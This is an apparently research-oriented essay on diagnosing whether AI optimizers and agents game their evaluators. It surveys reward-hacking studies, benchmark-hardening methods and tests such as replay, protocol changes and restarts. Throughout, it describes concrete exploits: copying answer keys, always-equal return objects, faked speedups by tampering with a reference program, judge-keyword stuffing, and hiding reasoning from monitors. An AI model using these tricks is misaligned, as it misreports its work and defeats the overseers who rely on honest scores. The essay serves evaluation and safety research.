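The researchers found these programs by reading them, and then excluded every CloudCast program that scored above 0.015. That is a reasonable way to protect a leaderboard, but an investigator would also want to see failed attempts. If the archive contains several programs that searched for the evaluator and never found it, selection cannot explain why they exist, because the search did not raise their scores.

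### Why readable code proves little

A language model writes fluent code even when its edit is a guess, so an exploit found blindly is about as likely to be readable as one the model targeted. Readability therefore barely helps to tell them apart. An unreadable exploit suggests blind search, although some unreadable strings fool even models they were never optimized against.

Prompts are even easier to read than code, but their effects are harder to predict. Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a one-line instruction can change a model's behavior substantially, while a long addition may do little. Someone who understands every word of a prompt may still not know why it scored well.

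The prompt that copied a judge's vocabulary is an extreme example of this uncertainty. In Wahi's system, an agent reviewed contract clauses and explained each finding, and a judge compared the explanation with one from a human reviewer. The judge tended to fail sound explanations that lacked a standard phrase. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation included a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. This change, described earlier, raised the pass rate to 80.0% without making the agent any more precise.

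We can easily see why this prompt worked, but it is much harder to tell whether the inner model understood why. Wahi describes the episode in two ways. In one passage, the optimizer "observed" that the judge gave certain keywords heavy weight and changed the prompt accordingly. In another, optimization pressure found that preference even though nothing in the history of edits pointed the optimizer to it. The prompt could have come from either targeted exploitation or blind discovery.

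The inner model could certainly have had the knowledge. In the system Wahi describes, one model reads the failed cases and the judge's verdicts and writes a diagnosis, which a second model uses to edit the prompt. If the diagnosis was that explanations failed because they lacked standard terms, adding those terms was sensible. The editing model may have believed that contract reviewers really wanted them. In that case, it would have precisely targeted the judge's flaw while mistaking it for part of the task.

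The best evidence would be the diagnosis and the editing model's reasoning from the round in which the preamble first appeared. If both mention what the judge rewards, the model probably added the preamble to raise the score. If the preamble was one of several arbitrary wording changes, the exploit probably came from selection.

### Explanations that come too late

A language model writes its text in order, so an explanation that follows an edit cannot have influenced that edit. Wahi tested the effect of order on the judge of code quality, using 54 code repositories and the same rubric wording throughout. The judge matched the reference score 42.6% of the time when it gave its score before its explanation, and 51.9% of the time when it had to explain first. Explaining first also reduced its average error from 0.72 to 0.57.

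This was a single run, and humans had scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, while a model calibrated to their scores rated the rest. But the result fits the idea that when a judge scores first, it then writes a justification for whatever number it chose. The same could easily happen when an optimizer has the model summarize each edit after making it.

In Wahi's system, each round starts a fresh copy of the editing model with no memory of earlier rounds. If someone later asks the model why it made an edit, it can only read the edit and guess, as any other reader would. Investigators can use the model's reasoning only if the optimizer saves it during the run.

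Written reasoning is most convincing when other evidence agrees with it. Wahi gives an example in which the component models were agents that reviewed contracts. The agents could open files, some of which held results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. They listed the directory, opened the files and copied the answers. One agent noted what the answer key required and wrote, "We will output this exact string." The agents passed all 47 cases this way, but passed 68.1% in a clean environment without tools.

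One of the 47 cases had a defective answer key, so to pass it an agent had to flag a period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest review would do that, so passing the case was good evidence that an agent had seen the key. The file access and the stated intention supported the same conclusion, and nobody had to rely on the agent's word.

### Models that write about their graders

Models have written openly about fooling their graders for some time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints reasoning that Baker and colleagues published in 2025 from OpenAI models in training. One model considers how to "circumvent verify to always return true". Another, whose reasoning ends with "Let's hack", keeps running out of time, works out that the tests only call the main function and check what it returns, and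 decides to return success immediately for empty input.

METR, which evaluates AI models, published figures on reward hacking in June 2025. Rogero reproduces a table of the rates under different prompts. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and stayed the same when the prompt included a request not to cheat. It fell to 70% with a request not to "reward hack" and rose to 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

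These rates show that simple instructions did little to prevent the behavior, but not what the model understood. A model would keep exploiting the scoring after a request not to cheat if it was doing so by accident or didn't think of its method as cheating. The model's reasoning is more informative. According to Rogero, agents have sometimes ignored instructions not to cheat even while mentioning them in their reasoning, so they had not overlooked the instructions.

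*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents explain their exploits. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek did multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up code. Each model could run commands, write Python and open files, and the instructions did not mention cheating or oversight. Fixed rules flagged a run if, for example, the agent read the grader's metadata or changed a protected file. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

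Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of their exploit episodes. No outer search chose among candidates, so selection during the run cannot explain these exploits.

In one episode, R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its performance. It read the script that checked submissions, inferred that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented figures with an empty model file. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time. If an inner model did the same, that would clearly be targeted exploitation, even if the model never described it as cheating.

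The 72% figure probably overstates how often agents reason about a grader. A typical rationale for opening a metadata folder was that it would be quicker than scanning hundreds of megabytes of logs. That rationale doesn't mention evaluation, and the agent may have considered the folder fair to use.

The models also exploited more when honest work became harder. Thaman made the tasks harder while keeping the same opportunities to cheat, and the exploit rate rose for all thirteen models, including the two that had started at zero (to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2% for Opus 4.5). The increases for those two are too small to be reliable on their own, but the overall pattern suggests that models turn to shortcuts when honest work takes a long time, as it often does late in a search.

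Restricting the agents' access to files reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 4.1%. Combining this restriction with three other defenses, including stricter checks on submissions, lowered the rate to 0.8% with almost no loss of task success. A record of which files the inner model opened is therefore worth keeping alongside its reasoning.

### Predicting the grader and exploiting it

DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but exploited the tasks in only 0.6% of cases. The models differ in their later training. R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. As Thaman acknowledges, this comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, but it raises the question of what such training teaches a model about its grader.

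In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to check which solutions worked. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete set and below 10% on the complete one.

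The researchers measured three abilities that people often lump together as "knowing about the grader". They used two other language models to score the coding model's written reasoning for each ability. They also asked the coding model direct questions about a fixed set of solutions, and looked for corresponding patterns in its internal activations. The abilities appeared in this order:

| Ability | Training step, from direct questions | Training step, from activations |
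|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting whether the grader will accept it | 47 | 43 |
| Identifying a gap in the grader to exploit | 103 | 96 |

Sustained hacking began only around step 164, more than 100 steps after the model could predict the grader. Predicting a grader is part of ordinary competence, since a conscientious programmer also thinks about which tests the code must pass. Proving that an inner model understood its evaluator is therefore far from proving that the model exploited it. The third ability is closer to proof of exploitation, but it also appeared about 60 steps before regular hacking.

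The model's reasoning also changed while the exploit stayed the same, which reading the code alone would not reveal. One exploit returned an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison in the tests succeeded. In an example from step 40, the model used this trick and believed that it had solved the problem. At step 140, it acknowledged that the trick did not solve the problem but used it again because the tests would accept it. Across a fixed set of hacks, the share that the model defended as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share that it admitted were wrong rose from 11% to 74%.

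Beigi and colleagues then removed the activation patterns for all three abilities. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. This drop in hacking is better evidence that the model used what it represented than its written reasoning is. But the removal also increased ordinary failures, so the patterns seem to support grader-fitted behavior in general, including some that was partly honest.

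Investigators can rarely repeat this on an AI-driven optimizer because the method requires access to the model's internals, which companies usually do not provide for their strongest models. The study also followed a model whose weights were changing, whereas in systems like AlphaEvolve or GEPA, the weights normally stay fixed while the search changes the inner model's input.

### When the reasoning is incomplete or false

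One objection is that a model may not write down what it is doing. In Thaman's figures, 28% of exploit episodes have no rationale. Beigi and colleagues found that in 32.7% of the cases where a model recognized a loophole when asked directly, its written reasoning had not mentioned it. The model was not necessarily hiding the loophole, because a question about a possible gap in the tests may lead a model to notice one it had not considered while writing the solution. The activation measurements have a similar weakness, since they come from prompts that ask the model to assess a finished solution.

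Silence is therefore much weaker evidence than an explicit statement. Suppose 72% of targeted exploits come with a written rationale about the evaluator, and 5% of accidental ones do too because the model happens to speculate about scoring. From even odds, finding a rationale raises the probability of targeted exploitation to about 94%, while finding none lowers it only to about 23%. The 5% is an assumption, and Thaman's 72% includes rationales that never mention a grader, so silence would be even less informative in a realistic calculation.

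If a model correctly describes a flaw in the evaluator before writing the code, it represented that flaw, whatever actually led to the edit. An unfaithful explanation mainly undermines the claim that the representation *caused* the exploit. An investigator can check whether the code uses the specific detail the model mentioned, and whether the parent program already contained the exploit. Experiments that change the model's representation of its grader test the causal claim more directly.

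The optimizer can also make the reasoning less reliable. Rogero recounts a finding by Baker and colleagues that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can lead it to obscure that reasoning while it continues to hack. A search that rejects candidates because of what the model wrote could apply a milder version of the same pressure. The surviving exploits would be those with innocent explanations, and if the archive stores these explanations, they will reach the inner model as examples of success. It is safer to save the reasoning for investigators and not use it to select candidates.

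## Trying the exploit on other evaluators

An investigator who has no reasoning to read, or does not trust it, can still score the winning candidate with other evaluators. A real improvement should hold up under any sound measure of the same goal. Other gains tend to disappear under some evaluators, and which ones make them disappear is a clue to where the gains came from.

### Three tests

The tests move step by step away from the original evaluator:

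1. Fresh tasks: the same evaluator scores the candidate on held-out tasks.
2. A protocol change: the evaluator presents or scores the tasks differently, but the tasks and correct answers stay the same.
3. An independent evaluator: someone else builds a new measure of the same goal, ideally with its own code, judging model and rubric.

The investigator should also run the starting program on every test. Changing a test can make the tasks harder for all programs, so the investigator needs to compare gains over the starting program, not raw scores.

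| Source of the gain | Fresh tasks | Protocol change | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Overfitting | Vanishes | May remain on the original tasks | Vanishes on fresh tasks |
| Blind discovery | Remains | Vanishes if the change removes the flaw | Vanishes unless the new evaluator shares the flaw |
| Targeted exploitation | Remains, unless the model copied task answers | Vanishes if the change removes the flaw | Vanishes unless the new evaluator shares the flaw |

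Overfitting can survive a protocol change because a program that has memorized the answers still has them after someone rearranges the files. Changing the protocol is therefore more useful on held-out tasks, where memorized answers don't help.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a change to how answers to logic puzzles are checked. A puzzle describes some trains and asks for a rule that picks out the eastbound ones. A model can skip the rule and state that train 0 is eastbound, and a checker that looks only at the labels will accept this. The test renames the trains consistently but leaves their colors and lengths alone, so a list of the old names fails while a real rule still works.

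*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the judge used in training with an independent panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel counts a criterion as met only if all three models agree that it is. The panel and the training judge use the same rubric, so any difference between their verdicts must come from the judge. But the panel will also miss any mistake in the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a case where a strong judge made no more errors in applying a medical rubric as training went on, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model's replies on 78.4% of prompts.

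Two judges may also disagree because one is stricter. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this by having both judges grade the model every 20 training steps. The gap between their scores stays constant if one judge is just stricter, but grows if the model is gaming one of them. An investigator could likewise rescore the old candidates in an optimizer's archive with a second evaluator. The round where the scores start to diverge is a good place to look for the edit that introduced the exploit.

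### Shortcuts that every task shares

Held-out tasks usually come from the same benchmark as the search tasks, so they have the same folder layout, file-naming style and output format. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) calls a shortcut *task-specific* if it depends on one task, such as a rule that recognizes a question's ID and opens the right document. A *benchmark-wide* shortcut depends on something all the tasks share, so it works on held-out tasks too.

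One of their examples is OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury bulletins. In the text version of these documents, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as "in millions of dollars", come directly before a table. A harness that tells the model to keep track of units uses information the task requires, while one that tells it to read the line above the table relies on a convention of this text conversion. Similarly, writing "Answer: C" so that the scorer can read it is ordinary adaptation, but choosing C because the correct answer is often in that position is a shortcut.

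Zhu and colleagues split an optimized harness's gain into two parts:

*G*(released) = *G*(neutral) + Δ

*G*(released) is the gain over the starting harness on the benchmark as released. *G*(neutral) is the gain on an ideal version without the shortcut, and Δ is the part of *G*(released) that is lost when the shortcut is removed.

Nobody can list every shortcut in a real benchmark, so the ideal version is usually out of reach. CHASE, their method, gives the job of finding shortcuts to a second AI agent. On OfficeQA it works like this:

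1. A coding agent called the Proposer edits the harness to raise its score on one set of tasks.
2. Another agent, the Challenger, studies the new harness and suggests eight protocol changes that might wipe out its gain.
3. Software rejects any change that alters the tasks themselves. CHASE tries two of the remaining changes on a second set of tasks.
4. The change that destroys more of the gain runs again on fresh tasks. If the gain still falls by at least 7.5 percentage points, CHASE adds the change to a permanent list.
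5. From then on, CHASE accepts a harness only if it loses no more than 5 points of its gain under each change on the list.

The software in step 3 makes seven checks and does not rely on the Challenger's assurance that a change is harmless. The change must not alter the question and answer, the content of the documents, the available tools and budgets, or the scorer's verdicts on sample answers. It may affect only what the Challenger declared, and it may not depend on particular questions or answers. It must also be repeatable, and reversible if it is claimed to be.

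In the first round on OfficeQA, the Proposer's harness gained 8.16 points on the search tasks. The Challenger's hypothesis was that this harness relied on the usual position of units and notes. It then wrote a change that put the text of each search result into a differently named, nested field, and the gain became a loss of 5.10 points. But the hypothesis has little support, because the change did not move any units or notes, and the harness's score stayed the same when the researchers later moved those as well. The harness evidently depended on the format of the search results, but we don't know why.

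CHASE's acceptance rule can also reject useful harnesses. One second-round harness gained 15.31 points on the released benchmark and 9.18 under the change, but CHASE rejected it because its gain shrank too much. The harness it eventually chose gained 4.08 points on the released benchmark and nothing under the change. An investigator should look at how much of the gain survives as well as how much disappears.

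### How much of the gain survived

Zhu and colleagues compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, an optimizer that filters its edits and checks them on held-out tasks but never changes the protocol. The clearest differences were on two benchmarks, with gains in percentage points over the starting harness:

| Benchmark | Optimizer | Gain as released | Gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Ledger | HarnessEvolve | 11.70 | 3.04 |
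| Syn-Ledger | CHASE | 5.29 | 23.08 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | HarnessEvolve | 8.57 | 3.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | CHASE | 11.43 | 10.48 |

Syn-Ledger gives the better evidence because the researchers built its shortcuts themselves and could remove them exactly. Its tasks require calculations from ledger documents. In the released version, the documents that contain the needed figures tend to have shorter file names and appear earlier in search results, among other clues. HarnessEvolve scored highest on the 208 held-out tasks, but it lost about three-quarters of its gain when the clues were removed.

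The starting harness's accuracy on Syn-Ledger also fell, from 81.89% to 15.22%. No optimizer had modified that harness, so a large drop in the raw score is not evidence that a search or an inner model gamed the metric.

The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 ask an agent to fix or extend real software. Here the protocol change put tags around the problem description and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output. The final test had only 21 tasks with five attempts each, or 105 attempts in total, and HarnessEvolve's lead over the starting harness shrank from nine successful attempts to four. The score differences between CHASE and HarnessEvolve were within the margin of error.

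The search for this protocol change was also very noisy. The change *increased* the gain of the harness under examination by 16 points on the ten tasks CHASE used to select it, but reduced the gain by 16 points on the ten tasks CHASE used to confirm it. I think the SWE-Bench result illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that HarnessEvolve had learned a shortcut.

The paper also proves that if some sequence of the listed changes would remove every shortcut, the losses measured under those changes give an upper bound on how much of the gain can come from shortcuts. The bound includes an allowance for sampling error of √(8 ln(4*k*/α)/*n*), for *k* versions of the benchmark and *n* tasks, and holds with probability at least 1−α/2. With two versions and 97.5% confidence, the allowance is 73 percentage points for OfficeQA's 76 final tasks. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 16,000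 tasks, so the bound is of little practical use for benchmarks of this size.

Losing a gain under a protocol change does not always mean the harness used a shortcut. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the Challenger added a field to each search result that stated an offset of −10 lines, and left the text unchanged. One harness lost 9.78 points of its gain on the confirmation tasks. The released benchmark had no such field, so the harness could not have been exploiting it. The new field may have confused the model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that calling such sensitivity a shortcut requires deciding which features of the format users can count on.

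### Gains that did not reach new tasks

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, put three optimizers through the fresh-task test: GEPA, Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL, a product of the company where all three researchers work. Each optimizer had 200 runs to improve the same agent on 12 hard TerminalBench-2 tasks. The researchers then tried the improved agents on 10 new tasks from the same benchmark, with two attempts per task. They report the results for the original 12 tasks and for all 22, from which we can work out the results for the new tasks alone:

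| Agent | 12 original tasks | All 22 tasks | 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 62.5% | 56.8% | 50% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 35% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 70% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 65% |

GEPA's agent did worse than the starting agent on the new tasks, but only by three attempts out of 20. Its prompt is stronger evidence of overfitting. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons for three of the original tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. GEPA's reflection model also wrote the names of those tasks into the prompt, so the task-specific lessons are unlikely to be there by chance.

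GEPA recovered to 72.7% on all 22 tasks after a second round of optimization that included the new ones. By then its prompt was 195 lines long and had lessons for two more named tasks. Meta-Harness had made general repairs, such as better detection of when a command had finished. These carried over well, but its second round made the agent worse.

RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve, and its harness doesn't refer to specific tasks. But the harness requires the agent to look for the program that will check its work before it can finish. It also advises the agent to read any tests it finds and work out what the checker will request. A careful programmer would do much the same, so this could be a real improvement. It could equally be a loophole that works across the benchmark, because advice to find the grader helps on every task where the grader is within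 reach. Moving the grading files out of the agent's reach would settle the question, but testing on more TerminalBench-2 tasks would not.

### Why transfer does not reveal intent

When a gain holds up on fresh tasks but disappears under an independent evaluator, the optimizer probably found a loophole. We still don't know whether it found the loophole blindly. Blind search has produced exploits that work on many evaluators, so an exploit of this kind doesn't have to reflect any understanding of how evaluators work.

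In the best-known example, from 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of text that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings looked like gibberish. The search used gradients from open models, which show how small changes to the text affect a model's output. This gave it more information than random mutation would have, but it involved no reasoning about why a string worked. Some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots that had not been used in the search.

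Judging models can share weaknesses in the same way. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges that compare answers to math problems with a reference solution. A judge called R1-Distill-Verifier accepted a single opening brace, "{", as a correct answer on 63% of the problems, and the model it was built from accepted it on 13%. Qwen3.6-35B accepted it on 84.7%, but the related Qwen3.8-27B never did. Whether the exploit transfers therefore depends heavily on which second judge the investigator picks, and a model can produce a brace without understanding judges.

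An exploit can fool the evaluator meant to catch it. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model against judges that reason before they score. The model's replies also fooled the separate "gold" judge used to measure real quality, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

A highly targeted exploit, however, may work on only one evaluator. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes one from KernelBench. The evaluator calculated speedup by dividing a reference program's running time by the candidate's. An agent searched Python's memory for the reference program and altered it to do pointless multiplications before each timing. The evaluator reported a 93,862-fold speedup. Agents found this exploit twice when they could read the evaluator's code, and never in 49 attempts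 without access to it.

That exploit wouldn't work on an evaluator that ran the reference program in a separate process. Failing to transfer doesn't prove that an exploit was targeted either, since Thompson's evolved circuit also depended on the exact place where the search had tested it.

### The exploit and the ability to find exploits

The tests so far have moved the winning candidate to a new evaluator. We can also ask whether the *ability* to find exploits transfers. If someone repairs the evaluator and empties the archive, a blind search has to start again because it keeps what it has found in the archive, while a model that can work out an evaluator's weaknesses still has that ability.

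Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, show how far apart the two can be. They started with 102 command-line tasks and moved the grading into a separate environment that the agent could not modify. Then a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, repeatedly attacked and repaired the evaluators. At each stage, the researchers told the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol to cheat and recorded how often it succeeded:

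| What the attacker had | Original | Separate grading | After repeated repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of known exploits | 88.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| No hints | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| The evaluator's code | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |

Separating the grading made the known exploits almost useless. But an attacker that could read the new evaluator succeeded at least as often as before. In one task, the agent had to correct a calculation in an astronomy library. The grading now ran in a fresh environment, but the system still copied the agent's whole working folder into it, so the agent could replace the real tests with its own.

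These results measure how well a model can cheat when told to, without an outer search. They don't measure how often a model would cheat when simply asked to improve a program. But they show that an exploit's failure on a repaired evaluator is very poor evidence that the model can't find another exploit.

### Closing the loophole and starting again

An investigator could test an optimizer for this ability by closing the loophole, emptying the archive and restarting the search with its ordinary instructions. The investigator would then count how many samples the inner model produces before a new exploit appears, and average that count over several restarts.

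A blind search tends to find the easiest loopholes first, so it should usually take longer to find each new exploit as the repairs accumulate. Suppose careless edits hit an evaluator's three loopholes once in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 draws. The first exploit takes about 90 draws on average. After someone closes the easiest loophole, the next exploit takes about 900 draws, and when only the hardest loophole is left, it takes 10,000. If the model understands the evaluator, it should keep finding exploits quickly as long as there is a flaw it can recognize.

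Nobody appears to have published this experiment for an AI-driven optimizer. Zhong and colleagues come close with a loop in which one model attacks an evaluator, a second repairs it, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. The loop runs for at most ten rounds, with up to three attempts per round, and stops early if all three attempts fail. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a similar cycle and finds that three rounds can bring the rate of successful exploits close to zero if the benchmark was well designed to begin with. Both attackers are meant to find exploits, so the number of attempts is weak evidence about an optimizer that is trying to do honest work.

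Lyu and colleagues restarted the process without telling the model to cheat, but they trained its weights instead of using an outer search. They first taught a small model to produce 14 kinds of empty reply at controlled rates, then trained it with a judge as its only source of reward. They calculated the *exposure* of each kind of reply by multiplying how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The reply with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, while the reply that the judge accepted most often did so in only six.

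They then repeated four runs, blocking one kind of reply in each. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them. In two of the runs, they had blocked the exploit that took hold the first time, and a new one took hold only 10 and 20 training steps later than the old one had, in runs of 300 steps.

A second exploit can therefore appear quickly without insight into the judge, if the model often produces replies that the judge wrongly accepts. Here the researchers had made such replies unusually common. A quick second exploit points to targeting only if it appears much sooner than the rate of such replies predicts. An investigator could estimate that rate by sampling edits from the same model, without giving it information about the evaluator, and running them through the repaired evaluator.

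Suppose this gives a rate of one exploit per 1,000 draws, but the full optimizer finds a new one within 20 draws in each of five restarts. At the estimated rate, the chance of this is about three in a billion, so the information about the evaluator must be helping. The investigator can then check the new exploits for signs that the model aimed at the flaw. If the optimizer instead takes about as many draws as the estimated rate predicts, blind discovery is enough to explain the result.

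A restart that finds no exploit is harder to interpret. If 3,000 independent draws contain none, we can be about 95% confident that the exploit rate is below one in 1,000, but the rate may be low because the evaluator has no flaws left to find. The investigator could leave a known flaw in place so that there is one to find.

The repair must also leave honest work as easy as before. Thaman's agents exploited more when the tasks became harder, so an evaluator that rejects good solutions could lead to new exploits. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked repairs against a single reference solution for each task. The check missed that the repairs blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, because none of the reference solutions used it.

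## Changing one part of the system at a time

Restarting the search after a repair shows how quickly an optimizer finds new exploits, but the search and the model are still working together. In the next experiments, an investigator separates them by removing or changing one part, rerunning the optimizer and counting the exploits again. The count should include every candidate, because the search keeps exploits that score well, which makes them more common among the winners than among all the model's edits.

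Five changes are worth trying:

| Change | Overfitting | Blind discovery | Targeted exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the search | Smaller gain if luck had built up over many rounds | Exploit appears only as often as chance slips do | Exploit may appear in the first few draws |
| Replace the model with random edits | Some gain remains | Simple exploits still appear | Exploit disappears |
| Hide the evaluator's code | Little change | Little change | Exploit becomes rarer, unless the model can guess the flaw |
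| Restrict the edits | Smaller gain | Exploit becomes rarer | Exploit becomes rarer, or the model finds another route |
| Change what the model believes about its grader | No change | No change | Exploits follow the belief |

### Removing the search

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed the logs of 600 evolutionary runs. The runs covered three search strategies and five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each combination of strategy and task. GPT-5-mini wrote the programs. For each task, the researchers also sampled 8,000 independent programs using only the task description.

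In the comparison, both methods used the same total number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, so each evolved program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while each independent one took 4,000 to 6,000. The same number of tokens therefore allows about six times as many independent attempts.

On these terms, evolution's best score beat sampling's by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairings. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Evolution won those by 23% to 28%. These margins are lower bounds, since evolution was still improving when the sampling pool ran out. Evolution's lead also depended on the model, averaging 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the tasks.

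A flaw in the evaluator made one result look like a far bigger gain. The task was to order 300 database transactions so that they finish sooner, and a strategy called AdaEvolve seemed to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06. Its winning program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, but the evaluator accepted the schedule anyway. When the researchers excluded incomplete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02.

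We can't attribute this exploit to the search without knowing whether the 8,000 independent programs also contained it. Oved and colleagues audited both sides of the comparison with the same code but do not report how many sampled programs failed. The ratio of 5.06 suggests that none used the same trick, because such a program would have scored about as high as AdaEvolve's winner. This inference does not hold if the researchers removed such programs before calculating the ratio.

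Even a pool with no exploits would be weak evidence. Three of the 120 transaction-scheduling runs ended with the exploit, an incomplete schedule. The 120 runs produced 24,000 programs, so the exploit arose from scratch about once in 8,000 programs. If independent draws contained it equally often, a pool of 8,000 would have none 37% of the time. This calculation uses only first appearances because in the worst run more than a third of the candidates had the exploit's score, and counting them all would overstate how often it arises from scratch.

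Independent sampling also removes both the selection of high scorers and the history that the model reads. An extra run can separate their effects by keeping the archive and the usual prompts but choosing parents at random. If exploits are just as frequent in new edits, the model is probably responding to the history. If they become rare, selection was probably needed to build them up in steps.

Some exploits appear before the search has had time to contribute much. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, reports four cases in which strong models exploited lenient scorers, usually within a single iteration. Selection over many iterations cannot explain an exploit that appears on the first attempt, though the model could still have produced it by accident.

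### Replacing the model

To test a replacement model fairly, an investigator must put it in exactly the same position as the original. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tools that make this possible. EvoTrace is a collection of 121 recorded runs from four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), with the full text of every program and prompt. EvoReplay reconstructs any moment in those runs and repeats it with something changed.

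The simplest test is to rerun the same prompt without changing anything. The researchers took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score and sent each saved prompt to a model ten more times. The replays almost never reproduced the original program, but the median replay produced a different program that earned 76% of the original's score. An investigator replaying an exploit should therefore count every program that uses the same flaw, even if the code looks quite different.

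An investigator can replay the prompt from just before an exploit first appeared. If the model writes the exploit again in, say, eight of ten replays, the first occurrence was hardly a rare slip. EvoReplay can also send the prompt to other models. If several of them write the same exploit, the prompt probably leads them to it, perhaps because the parent program already contains half of it. If only the original model writes it, something about that model contributes to the exploit, but that may be carelessness rather than understanding.

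Comparing models also takes a lot of data. Oved and colleagues found no incomplete schedules among 118 winners when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the transaction-scheduling programs, and 3 among 120 when GPT-5-mini wrote them. If both models were equally prone to the exploit, all three cases would still come from GPT-5-mini about one time in eight.

Models often bring back ordinary code that the search has dropped, so a model that keeps bringing back a dropped exploit isn't necessarily determined to use it. In EvoTrace, about 30% of the lines that a typical run added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier.

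EvoReplay can also take the language model out almost entirely. It uses a model once, to list the adjustable constants in a program, such as a step size or a number of restarts, and a sensible range for each. Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that uses the scores so far to predict which values are worth trying next, then tunes the constants with 24 evaluations per program. This tuning improved 22 of 36 programs taken from the middle of runs. It matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases where EvoReplay compared the two.

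The optimizer in this test receives only numbers. If it can reproduce a suspicious gain, the gain can be explained without assuming that a model understood the evaluator. But the optimizer cannot add or delete code, so an exploit it fails to reproduce could still have arisen by accident through a code change.

Pelleriti and colleagues also checked for overfitting on ALE-Bench. They took the best programs from 30 pairings of a framework and a problem and rescored them on the private tests, which the search had not used. They report that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that the private result got worse as the public score rose. The counts are small, and they put three frameworks above 30%, not two: EvoX overfitted on three of eight problems, OpenEvolve on three of nine, ShinkaEvolve on two of six and GEPA on one of seven.

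Two of EvoX's losses were only 1 and 3 points on the competition's rating scale, while OpenEvolve lost 1,995 points on one problem. The problem predicted overfitting better than the framework did. Three of the four frameworks overfitted on the same problem, which suggests that its public tests predicted private test results poorly regardless of the search.

Zhao and colleagues varied both the coding agent and the search strategy in SpecBench. With Claude Code, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests was 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. With Codex, the gap was largest under a strategy that always keeps the best candidate so far, and with OpenCode, under tree search. Changing only the search would therefore have led to different conclusions depending on the agent. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which fits the earlier finding that most of SpecBench's gap is unfinished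 engineering. If skill at working out the tests were the main cause, we would expect stronger models to have larger gaps.

### Hiding the evaluator's code

If a model exploits a flaw that it found by reading the evaluator's code, hiding the code should make the exploit rarer. When agents were told to cheat on KernelBench, only those that could read the evaluator found the exploit that slowed down the reference program. Agents with ordinary instructions show a similar pattern. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task, and told agents to follow the written task. An agent could then pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version, and hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero.

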